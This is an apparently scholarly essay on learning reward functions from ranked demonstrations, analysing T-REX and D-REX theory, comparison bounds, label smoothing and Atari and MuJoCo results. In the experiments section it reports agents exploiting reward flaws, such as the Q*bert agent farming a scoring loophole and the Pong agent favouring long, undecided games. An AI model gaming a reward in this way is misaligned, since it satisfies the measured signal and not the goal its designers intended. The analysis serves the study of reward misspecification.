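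The last row of the table is the most serious. In the parcel example, the rewards 10, 9, −100 and the rewards 10, 1, 0 produce the same ranking, but they make different actions optimal when the floor is slippery. This problem can arise even if the floor was slippery throughout training, because a judge who saw every possible outcome would still have ranked them in the same order. Skalse and colleagues find that most types of data they study, including demonstrations by an optimal expert, are sufficient to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because in an environment with chance the best policy depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Without chance, the order is enough, because each policy produces one trajectory from each starting state and the best policy produces the highest-ranked one.

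A judge could supply the missing information by comparing gambles. A judge with the true rewards would choose a certain late delivery over a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an on-time delivery and a 10 per cent chance of a destroyed parcel. This choice excludes the rewards 10, 1, 0. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete ranking of such gambles leaves undetermined only the scale of the rewards, shaping with equal starting potentials, and the rewards on unreachable steps. Ranking policies by expected return compares gambles of this kind, but ranking individual runs does not.

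### Changed dynamics

Comparisons have one theoretical advantage over demonstrations when the environment changes. An expert chooses between actions based on their average rewards, and very different outcome rewards can have the same average. On the slippery floor, action $a$ delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, and destroys it with probability 0.1, for a reward of −100, so its average reward is −1. If the reward may depend on the action as well as the outcome, then giving $a$ a reward of −10 for on-time delivery and +80 for destroying the parcel produces the same average, since 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 80 = −1. An expert on this floor would behave the same way under either reward, whether the expert is optimal or merely favours better actions. If the chance of destruction rises to one half, the average reward of $a$ is 35 under the false reward, so the robot will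 choose $a$ even though its true average is −45.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general form of this. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, data that shows only the expert's policy is compatible with any average reward for an action. A comparison of two outcomes of the same action excludes the false reward, because the judge ranks the on-time delivery above the destroyed parcel. Rankings lose this advantage if the reward depends only on the current state, as in T-REX and D-REX, because reward then cannot be shifted between the outcomes of one action.

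Comparisons do not have this advantage for steps that were unreachable during training. No trajectory contains those steps, so their rewards are arbitrary, and a change in the dynamics can make them reachable. Brown and colleagues suggest that D-REX's noise helps with changes in dynamics, as a substitute for demonstrations in several environments that is easier to collect. Random actions take an agent to states that a policy without noise would rarely visit, but only to states it can reach in the training environment. They also provide only the order of the outcomes, not the size of the differences.

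All these theorems assume unlimited data from a judge who behaves exactly as modelled. Twelve ranked runs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons, so the rewards that fit them include all the ambiguous ones above and many that a complete ranking would exclude.

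## Theory: how many comparisons are needed and what they must cover

Part (b) of the 2019 claim holds that many pairwise constraints together restrain the network. Brown and colleagues state in the D-REX paper that seven random comparisons remove 99 per cent of the false rewards, but this figure depends on an assumption that fails for the rewards closest to the true one. Which states and features the comparisons involve also matters, more than the number of comparisons.

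### Halving the false rewards

If the reward is again assumed to be a weighted sum of features, each comparison keeps the weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary and excludes the rest. Suppose there are $J$ false weight vectors and $X$ possible comparisons, and let $T$ be the number of false vectors each comparison excludes, summed over all comparisons. A comparison drawn at random excludes $T/X$ false vectors on average. If every comparison excludes half of the false vectors, then $T = XJ/2$ and the first draw excludes $J/2$.

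The second draw will do less if many of the vectors it excludes have already gone. Brown and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the same number of comparisons, $T/J$, excludes each false vector. Removing $T/X$ vectors then lowers the total $T$ by $T^2/(JX)$, which is half of it. Since $J$ and $T$ have both halved, the situation is the same as before on a smaller scale, and the next draw again excludes half of what is left. After $k$ comparisons,

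$$J_k = \frac{J_0}{2^k}.$$

This is the basis of their Theorem 2, by which $\log_2(J_0/\epsilon)$ random comparisons are enough to bring the number of false vectors down to $\epsilon$. Corollary 1 restates it in percentages. Removing $x$ per cent takes

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

comparisons, which is 6.6 for 99 per cent and just under 10 for 99.9 per cent.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

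- The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and every comparison agrees with it.
- There are finitely many candidate weight vectors, and those that agree with every possible comparison are a negligible share of them.
- The comparisons are a uniform random sample from a very large number of possible ones.
- Each comparison excludes half of the candidates.
- Each false candidate conflicts with equally many comparisons.

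Brown and colleagues concede that sampling random half-spaces is infeasible in practice, and offer D-REX's noisy trajectories as a substitute. The assumption that all false candidates conflict with equally many comparisons would fail even with perfect random sampling. A weight vector that points almost the same way as the true one orders almost every pair correctly, so only a small fraction of comparisons can exclude it, whereas a vector that points the opposite way gets every pair wrong, so the first comparison excludes it.

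### The same calculation with two features

A case with two features is small enough to solve exactly. The calculation is not in the D-REX paper. Only the direction of the weight vector matters for the order, so each candidate reward is a point on a circle. A comparison draws a line through the centre at a random angle and keeps the half that contains the true direction. A candidate at an angle $\theta$ from the true direction survives unless the line falls between them, which happens with probability $\theta/\pi$. It survives $k$ independent comparisons with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^k$, and averaging over all candidates gives the expected share that remains:

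$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi}\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)^{k}\,d\theta = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Removing 99 per cent of the directions therefore takes 99 comparisons rather than seven. The first comparison removes half, as in the corollary, but later ones remove a smaller share because most of the remaining directions are close to the true one, and a random line seldom separates them from it. The same calculation on a sphere covers three features.

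| Random comparisons | Share left if each one halves the set | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 19.6% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 21 | 0.00005% | 4.5% | 0.96% |
| 99 | practically 0 | 1% | 0.05% |

The corollary becomes more accurate as the number of features grows. With a hundred features, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to the true one, so each of the first few comparisons removes about half of those that remain, and seven are again enough to remove 99 per cent.

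The volume of the feasible set of rewards, which the D-REX paper uses to measure reward ambiguity, is a poor guide to how well a reward from that set will order new trajectories. A comparison excludes exactly those rewards that would have predicted it wrongly. If the next comparison will exclude half of the remaining rewards, a reward picked at random from them has an even chance of predicting it wrongly. Rapid shrinkage is therefore a sign that the remaining rewards are still inaccurate. With a hundred features and seven comparisons, 99 per cent of the false rewards have been excluded, but a typical remaining reward still misorders nearly half of all new pairs. With two features and 98 comparisons, the next comparison excludes only about 1 per cent of the remaining rewards, because those rewards have become accurate.

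Learning theorists have studied the accuracy question for decades under another name. Each comparison gives a difference in feature counts, $\Delta$, and a label for the side of the boundary on which it falls, so learning the weights from comparisons is the same task as learning a linear separator, a flat boundary between two classes of points. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives the known result for points spread uniformly over a ball. With $d$ features, a learner that wants an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, needs a number of labels on the order of

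$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Halving the error takes twice as many comparisons, consistent with the $1/(k+1)$ above. For a hundred features and an error rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives about ten thousand comparisons, up to a constant factor.

This holds for passive learning, in which the labelled examples arrive at random. An active learner chooses which examples to have labelled, and the same work presents an active algorithm that needs exponentially fewer labels for a broad class of distributions. With two features, an active learner can choose each comparison so that its line cuts the remaining arc in half, and seven comparisons leave 1/128 of the circle. The rate in the corollary is therefore attainable with well-chosen comparisons, but not with random ones. T-REX cannot choose its comparisons, because its ranking is complete before training starts. Even an active learner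 cannot always produce two trajectories whose features differ in exactly the direction it needs.

### Sixty-six pairs and eleven constraints

Unlike random comparisons, pairs taken from a ranking are not independent. The 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the rest of T-REX's 66 pairs, so putting 66 into the corollary would wrongly give $2^{-66}$ as the fraction of false rewards that remain.

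Using 11, which gives a fraction of 1/2,048, would be wrong in the other direction. Neighbours in a finished ranking are not random pairs, because identifying them requires sorting the trajectories. Suppose that each trajectory has its own feature, so that a reward can put them in any order. There are 12! orders, about 479 million, and by symmetry each takes up an equal share of the volume. The ranking then leaves one part in 479 million, equivalent to about 29 halvings. With fewer features, most of these orders are impossible and the ranking rules out less of the volume. With only two features, the feasible set is an arc of the circle, and two of the constraints determine its ends while the rest are redundant.

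The number of pairs also affects the statistics when the judge makes mistakes. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to complete rankings. It treats the judge as picking the best of the twelve trajectories, then the best of the remaining eleven, and so on, with probability

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{12}\frac{\exp \hat J(\tau_{(k)})}{\sum_{j\ge k}\exp \hat J(\tau_{(j)})},$$

where $\tau_{(k)}$ is the trajectory in place $k$ from the top. The last factor is always 1, because only one trajectory is left, so the model counts 11 choices instead of 66 comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two ways of fitting a reward to ranked data. Splitting the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT, leads to the right reward in the limit, and so does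 the complete model. But the complete model has a smaller variance for large samples, so it gets closer to the truth with the same number of rankings. Extra pairs do not compensate for the wrong assumption that they are independent.

D-REX produces larger numbers of both kinds. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues generated five runs at each of 20 noise levels and ranked runs only across levels, which gives 4,750 ranked pairs. Of these, 475 are between neighbouring levels, and the rest follow from them. For the Atari games, 20 runs at each of five levels give 4,000 ranked pairs, including 1,600 between neighbouring levels. Many of these trajectories come from the same cloned policy with slightly different amounts of noise, so their feature differences will often point in similar directions and rule out mostly the same rewards.

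The labels are also less certain than a judge's. In a theoretical argument in the appendix of the D-REX paper, the cloned policy has many actions to choose from and picks the best one with a fixed probability $\beta$ in every state. If it acts at random with probability $\epsilon$, a run of $T$ steps contains $T(1-\beta(1-\epsilon))$ suboptimal actions on average. For $\beta = 0.8$ and 1,000 steps, that is 400 at a noise level of 0.25 and 600 at 0.5. Levels 0.05 apart differ by 40, so around the middle of the range, chance would reverse the order of two runs from neighbouring levels about 4 per cent of the time. The number of suboptimal actions doesn't measure lost reward, since a single bad action can end a game. The argument also treats the states as independent, which ignores compounding errors.

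Cutting trajectories into segments adds constraints that the ranking does not already imply, but some of the new labels can be wrong. Suppose the better of two runs has four segments with true returns of 9, 7, 6 and 2 (total 24), and the worse run has four segments worth 5 each (total 20). The ranking is correct, but of the 16 labelled pairs of segments it produces, the four that involve the segment worth 2 are wrong. A learner that treated the labels as strict inequalities would have to discard the true reward. A learner that minimises a loss can leave some labels violated, provided that the features don't let it tell the two runs apart. A flexible network may instead satisfy all 16 labels by rewarding something that appears in every segment of the better run and none of the worse, such as a background colour. Adding more segments from the same two runs would not correct the mistake.

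### States that the comparisons do not reach

The number of constraints is therefore only part of the problem. Take a task with six states, in which each state has its own reward $r_1$ to $r_6$. Three trajectories pass through states {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 4, 5}, and a judge ranks them in that order, the best one first. The first comparison gives

$$r_1 + r_2 + r_3 > r_1 + r_2 + r_4,$$

which reduces to $r_3 > r_4$. In the same way, the comparison of {1, 2, 4} with {1, 4, 5} reduces to $r_2 > r_5$. The remaining comparison follows from these two. A perfect ranking of three trajectories has produced two inequalities for six unknowns.

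State 1 appears in every trajectory, so its reward cancels, and the ranking would be the same whether it were the best state in the task or the worst. State 6 appears in no trajectory, so the ranking doesn't constrain its reward either. The rewards of the other states are constrained only loosely. For example, rewards of 11, 1, 0 and 10 for states 2, 3, 4 and 5 satisfy the ranking, even though state 5 occurs only in the worst trajectory and is worth ten times as much as state 3, which occurs only in the best.

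A learner trained with the ranking loss will not return that reward, but the reasons have little to do with the evidence. If all six rewards start at zero, the first training step raises $r_2$ and $r_3$ by equal amounts, lowers $r_4$ and $r_5$ by the same amount and leaves $r_1$ and $r_6$ unchanged. State 6 then ranks above states 4 and 5 because its reward is still zero. If $r_6$ had started at a random value of 3, state 6 might rank above every other state, and an agent that could reach it would go there. This is the simplest form of overfitting to visited states, which ranking neither causes nor prevents.

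The learner can generalise to state 6 only through features that state 6 shares with the other states. Suppose the reward is a single weight times a measure of progress, which is 0 for states 1 and 5, 1 for state 4, 2 for state 2, 3 for state 3 and 4 for state 6. Both inequalities then imply that the weight is positive, so state 6 has the highest reward. T-REX aims for this extrapolation, which is correct if the judge values progress. Now suppose the reward also depends on a second feature, the presence of fire, which is 1 in state 6 and 0 elsewhere. None of the comparisons involves a difference in fire, so they leave its weight undetermined, and more trajectories through states 1 to 5 would not change that.

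### Bounds that depend on coverage

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a general bound. They assume a reward that is linear in known features and a judge whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\hat w$ the weights that best fit $n$ comparisons, and $\Delta_i$ the difference in summed features between the two trajectories of comparison $i$. Except with probability $\delta$,

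$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w^*)\cdot\Delta_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted difference in return, over the pairs in the data. It falls with the square root of $n$, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, where a judge without mistakes would need only twice as many.

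The bound covers only the compared pairs. In the six-state example, an error of 50 in $r_1$ or $r_6$ adds nothing to the left-hand side, because no $\Delta_i$ contains either state. The guarantee weakens gradually as coverage falls. If only 1 per cent of the comparisons isolate the effect of some feature, the bound on the error in its weight is ten times as large as if all of them did, because the feature contributes only a hundredth of its squared error to the average above. The weight of a feature that differs only in combination with others is even harder to bound, because errors in the weights can offset each other.

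A reward that is accurate on the compared pairs may also not be enough to produce a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons $n$ greater than one, there are cases in which picking the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 of reward on average. This method favours actions whose rewards are overestimated by chance, and these errors are largest where there are few comparisons. A pessimistic policy does well in the same cases. It lowers each action's estimated reward by a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

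Pessimism itself requires the data to cover what a good policy would do. This is a problem for a learner like T-REX, which is meant to go beyond the demonstrations. Whether the condition can hold depends on the features. A twenty-metre run visits positions that no five-metre run reached, but if distance is a feature, the shorter runs already differ in it and no new kind of data is needed for the longer one. If each position has its own reward, as in the six-state table, the data don't cover the longer run, and a pessimistic agent will stop at five metres. A neural network learns its own features, so nobody can check beforehand which case it is closer to.

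The D-REX paper has a guarantee for extrapolation too, and it makes a still stronger demand. Theorem 1 writes the true reward as the learned one plus an error $\epsilon(s)$ for each state. With learned weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is certain to beat the average demonstration if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

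The left side is how far the demonstrations' return falls short of the optimal return. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature count between the learned and the optimal policy, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward over all states. The proof splits the difference in return between the two policies into a part from their feature counts and a part from the reward errors. At worst, the learned reward is too low by $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ at every step of the optimal policy and too high by the same amount at every step of the learned one. The discounted sum of these errors gives the last term.

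With $\gamma = 0.99$, that term is 200 times the largest error. If the demonstrations fall 20 short of the optimal return and the feature counts match perfectly, the guarantee requires the reward to be correct to within 0.1 in every state. An error of 0.2 in a single state voids the guarantee, even if the demonstrator, the learned policy and the optimal policy never visit that state.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. One line of the proof contains the difference between the highest and lowest error, which does not change when a constant is added to the reward. Keeping that difference in the final bound would prevent a harmless constant from counting as a large error. The bound could also be tightened by replacing the worst-case error over all states with the errors in states that the optimal and learned policies visit, but a set of mediocre demonstrations includes neither policy.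 The theorem applies to any reward estimate, whether or not it was learned from rankings. Brown and colleagues connect it to rankings only by arguing that a smaller feasible set should mean a smaller error. The six-state example shows that this need not hold for states that no comparison reaches.

### A loss without a minimum

So far the learner could pick any reward that fits the comparisons, or the one that fits best. With clean labels, no reward fits best under the ranking loss, because scaling up any reward that orders every pair correctly lowers the loss further towards zero. This is still true of the loss Christiano and colleagues used, which allows for random answers. If it assumes that one answer in ten is random, the loss on a correct label levels off at about 0.05 instead of zero, but widening the reward gap between the two options still lowers it.

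This growth in scale can also be useful. Suppose two pairs have predicted gaps of 1 and 3, with losses of 0.31 and 0.05. If the scale rises fivefold, the losses fall to 0.007 and 0.0000003, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the pair with the narrower gap. In a linear model with a large but limited scale, the best fit is therefore close to the direction that makes the narrowest gap as wide as possible. This is the margin principle, and it narrows the choice among rewards that all fit the ranking. But the effect depends on the limit on the scale, and it applies only to pairs in the data.

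The harm arises when some comparisons are common and others are rare. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) studies this in a bandit, a task that consists of a single choice among a few options, called arms. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. The data contains 1,000 comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2 and one comparison of arm 1 with arm 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 wins 73 per cent of its comparisons on average. Over 1,000 comparisons with arm 2, its observed win rate is close to that average, so the fitted gap between the two arms is close to the true gap of 1. The single comparison with arm 3 has only one outcome, so the best fit puts arm 3 infinitely far below arm 1 if it loses and infinitely far above if it wins. Arm 3 wins 27 per cent of the time, and the agent then chooses it even though its true reward is 0.

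Their theorem states this for any number of comparisons $n$ above 500. They construct a bandit in which each comparison involves arm 3 with probability $1/n$. Arm 3 then appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and it wins with probability at least 0.26. Both happen with probability at least 0.09, in which case the fitted reward's loss on new comparisons exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount and the resulting policy earns nothing. This is consistent with the standard result that the fitted reward converges to the true one as data accumulates, because that result assumes that the frequency of each comparison stays fixed as $n$ grows, whereas here arm 3 becomes rarer. The construction is a fair model of long-tailed data, in which most of the items compared occur only once or twice.

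In T-REX's robot experiments, no pair of whole trajectories could have a reversed label. But with one label per pair, the loss pushes every gap in predicted return towards infinity, however small the true difference. A weight penalty, early stopping, or conflicting segment labels keep the gaps finite.

### Softening the labels

Practitioners often train a reward model for only one epoch (a single pass over the data) because its loss on held-out comparisons rises after that. Zhu and colleagues show why this helps in a bandit. If all arms start with the same reward, one step of training changes each arm's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example above, suppose arm 1 wins 730 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2 and loses its only comparison with arm 3. Wins minus losses is then 459 for arm 1, −460 for arm 2 and +1 for arm 3, so the agent picks arm 1 despite the misleading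 comparison with arm 3.

The single step works by leaving rarely compared arms near their starting values, whereas a pessimistic method would lower them. Arm 3's estimate is now far above arm 2's, although the two arms are equally bad. If arm 3 had been the best by a wide margin, one win would not have been enough to show it.

The method that gives the 2024 paper its title aims to train for longer without the runaway gaps. Each comparison has a label $y$, which starts at 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. In every epoch, the algorithm first trains the reward model on the current labels and then moves each label towards the model's own prediction $\hat P$:

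$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\hat P.$$

$\beta$ sets how fast the labels move. When a pair has many comparisons, the reward gap reaches the right value before the labels change much. With only one comparison, the reward moves so slowly that the label drifts to one half first. A label of one half means a tie, so the loss no longer pushes the gap towards infinity.

This depends on stopping training early enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that the predicted probability for a frequent pair comes close to the observed frequency as long as $\beta$ times the number of epochs remains small. They also prove that if training continues to convergence, every label becomes one half and every arm has the same reward, even with unlimited data. This is the constant reward that rankings were supposed to exclude. A second version of the algorithm weights comparisons by the model's confidence instead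 of changing their labels. The true reward is one of its fixed points, but in preliminary experiments this version did worse than the first and overfitted.

In a simulated bandit with 10 or 20 arms and 60 comparisons, ordinary training and a pessimistic variant both overfitted, while the smoothed method's loss on all pairs fell and then levelled off. Policies strongly optimised for the smoothed reward reached the best arm, while those optimised for the other two rewards got worse. The experiment used a single random seed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the pessimistic variant failed because they did not limit the size of the rewards, and its guarantee requires such a limit.

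They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons of chatbot answers. They relabelled the data using a larger judge model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores served as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the smoothed loss continued to fall. For each method, they used the reward model with the lowest validation loss to train a small language model. The judge's score declined after a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward but kept rising under the smoothed reward. On a second dataset, of summaries, the ordinary reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly dropped, yet the policies still differed clearly in quality, so held-out accuracy did not reflect most of the difference.

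The experiments give stronger evidence that the method works than that the explanation is right. The language experiments use $\beta = 0.7$. At that value, a label of 1 falls to 0.65 after one epoch if the model is undecided about the comparison, but the theorem requires labels to stay nearly fixed. Restoring the best checkpoint after each epoch may account for part of the stability. The judge also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which people do not.

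### Penalising unvisited behaviour

Smoothing deals with pairs that are rare in the data, but it has no effect on behaviour absent from the data, such as a visit to state 6, because there is no label to soften. Work from 2026 addresses that gap by constraining the reward. Kim and colleagues use several demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how suboptimal they are, and define a feasible set of rewards that respect these limits. They show that this set comes close to the set of rewards that make the true optimum optimal, even without a near-optimal demonstrator, provided that every seriously wrong reward would break at least one demonstrator's limit. Finitely many demonstrators are enough, though the proof does not give a number.

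For whatever remains uncovered, they propose a penalty. It requires that any action that no demonstrator took in a given state be worse than the best available one by at least a margin $\delta$. A policy that spends a share $m$ of its discounted time on such actions must then fall short of the optimum, under every reward in the set, by at least

$$\delta m - \epsilon_{\min},$$

where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest limit that any demonstrator declared. With $\delta = 0.01$, half the time spent on unseen actions and a best limit of 0.001, the shortfall is at least 0.004, on a scale where the rewards of all state-action pairs sum to 1. An agent trained on such a reward has no incentive to wander off into states with arbitrary values. It also has no incentive to try an action that every demonstrator overlooked, even if that action is what separates a mediocre run from an excellent one.

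## Experiments: rewards learned from ranked games and simulated robots

T-REX does not penalise unfamiliar behaviour, so a wrong reward for such behaviour can mislead its agent. Brown and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Both have a built-in true reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to rank the demonstrations and score the final agents.

### Three simulated robots

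The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah has two legs, Hopper one and Ant four, and each has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To make demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). They saved a copy of its policy every 5 training steps, for 500 steps, and recorded a 1,000-time-step run from each copy. They then ranked the runs by true return and gave T-REX only the worst ones. They call each set given to T-REX a stage, and each higher stage adds better runs to the one below it.

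The reward model is a small network that maps a single state to a number. Brown and colleagues trained it on 5,000 random pairs of segments, averaged five such networks, and added the simulator's usual penalty for large joint forces. They then trained a new PPO agent to maximise the total. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

They compared T-REX with two imitation methods. GAIL, the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon, received all the demonstrations in a stage, including the actions. BCO (behavioural cloning from observation) guesses which action led from each state to the next and then clones the guesses. It received only the best demonstration. Neither method used the ranking. The results are distances travelled, averaged over 25 runs:

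| Robot and stage | Ranked runs | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by training time | BCO | GAIL | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
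| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

The most impressive result was on Hopper at stage 1, where none of the nine demonstrations got further than about 3.7 but the T-REX agent reached 15.1, almost as far as an agent trained on the true reward. On HalfCheetah at stage 1, the T-REX agent went nearly four times as far as the best demonstration, but less than a quarter as far as it could have. It crawled like the early demonstrator, only faster, and approached an optimal gait only with the stage 3 demonstrations. The learned reward therefore extrapolated speed, which varied within the data, but did not lead the agent to a gait the demonstrator had not yet learned.

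GAIL also beat the best Hopper demonstration at all three stages, and it beat T-REX at stage 2. So, at least in this task, beating the best demonstration is not enough to show that the ranking helped.

The method clearly failed on Ant at stage 2. The agent covered a distance of 7.3, although one demonstration had covered 54.6 and BCO reached 26.6 without a reward model. Between stages 1 and 2, ranked runs increased from 12 to 40 and ranked pairs from 66 to 780, but the agent's distance increased only from 4.9 to 7.3. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that many pairwise constraints are enough to regularise the reward.

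### Predicted and true returns

An agent's score depends on the policy training as well as the reward model, so Brown and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. They plotted each trajectory's predicted return, rescaled to the range of the true returns, against its true return. The plots include trajectories much better than any demonstration. Beyond the range of the demonstrations, the points keep rising if the model has learned something close to the objective, but flatten or scatter if it has only memorised the ranking.

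For the robots, the researchers made these plots with stage 1 demonstrations. Predicted and true returns rose together for HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the correlation was weaker for Ant. Among the eight Atari games, extrapolation was accurate in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less accurate in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero.

These plots are the best direct evidence for part (b) of the 2019 claim, that many pairwise constraints help a network order unseen trajectories correctly, but they cover only certain unseen trajectories. In the D-REX paper, which uses the same kind of plot, the better trajectories came from PPO agents trained longer on the true reward. An agent that maximises the learned reward may reach states that no such trajectory contains.

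The plots for games have another weakness. Training on segments of equal length does not determine the constant term in the reward. If that constant is positive and better games last longer, predicted returns will rise with true returns even if the learned reward captures nothing else about the game. This matters less for the robot demonstrations, which all had the same length.

### Eight Atari games

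For each game, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 complete episodes from successive copies of a PPO agent in training. The reward model was a convolutional network that took four consecutive frames as input. The researchers blanked out the score, the number of lives, and other indicators such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest, so that the network could not use them to judge how well the player was doing.

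They trained the network on 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long. The segment from the better episode never started earlier than the one from the worse episode. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained this way scored nothing, so there they used 2,000 pairs of complete episodes with most frames removed. They passed the network's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and trained a PPO agent on the result for 50 million frames.

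BCO received the same 12 episodes. GAIL performed badly with poor demonstrations, so it received 10 episodes, including the actions, from the policy that produced the best demonstration. The last two columns below concern rankings by paid online workers.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | BCO | GAIL | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
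| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

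With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Space Invaders, the frames with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact. No demonstration had got that far, so the network had extrapolated beyond the states in its training data.

Pong is one of the seven successes because −2.0 is better than −6, but the agent still loses on average. Brown and colleagues write that T-REX "overfits to the suboptimal demonstrations" and learns to prefer long games without a clear winner. This is probably because the player lost in every demonstration and narrow losses take longer than crushing ones, so longer games ranked higher throughout the data. The ranking had no examples of quick wins, which are better than long, even games for a player good enough to win.

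In Hero, the agent scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration and 2,167 for BCO. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, in which the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies. They found the same pattern when they used 12 episodes per game from novice human players. T-REX scored 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best human scored 4,210, and also beat the best human in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge (best human 2,600) and 551 in Ms Pacman (best human 1,360). Both games also involve mazes and several objectives.

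Q\*bert is the opposite case, with a poor reward model and an excellent score. The agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a strategy that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The D-REX paper describes a known loophole in this game that yields almost unlimited points. A high score in Q\*bert is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

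Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with published results for an earlier system that requested 3,400 comparisons during training. That system scored 19 in Pong and 35,000 in Hero, the games in which T-REX had the most trouble, but T-REX did better in Breakout and Q\*bert. The comparisons made during training may have helped the earlier system, but it also had action labels and far better demonstrations.

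### Wrong labels and rankings by training time

To test how much T-REX depends on an accurate ranking, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring runs in the stage 1 Hopper ranking. Performance stayed reasonably good until about 15 per cent of the pairs (five or six of 36) were in the wrong order. These swaps mostly create mistakes between runs of similar quality, so a judge who put one of the best runs near the bottom could harm performance more with the same number of wrong pairs.

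For the games, the researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to watch two episodes side by side and choose the better one or answer "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair, took the most common one, and dropped pairs without a clear preference, which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs. Between 58.6 and 88.1 per cent of the resulting labels were correct. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Its score collapsed in Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, but also fell from −2.0 to −13.0 in Pong, where nearly 80 per cent were correct.

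The Beam Rider result is odd because only 63 per cent of the workers' labels were correct, when guessing would give 50 per cent, yet the agent scored slightly higher than it did with a perfect ranking. Something other than the workers' judgement probably guided the agent.

One candidate is the rule that the segment from the better episode never starts earlier than the other segment. Under this rule, a reward model that recognises only how far a game has progressed, and gives later frames a higher reward, would never put a training pair in the wrong order, even if the ranking were random. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to encourage rewards that rise with progress, and that the rule improved performance. In a game where progress is visible on the screen, as with the number of bricks left in Breakout, the rule provides much of what the model was supposed to learn from the ranking. A second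 candidate is a reward for staying alive, which the D-REX experiments tested.

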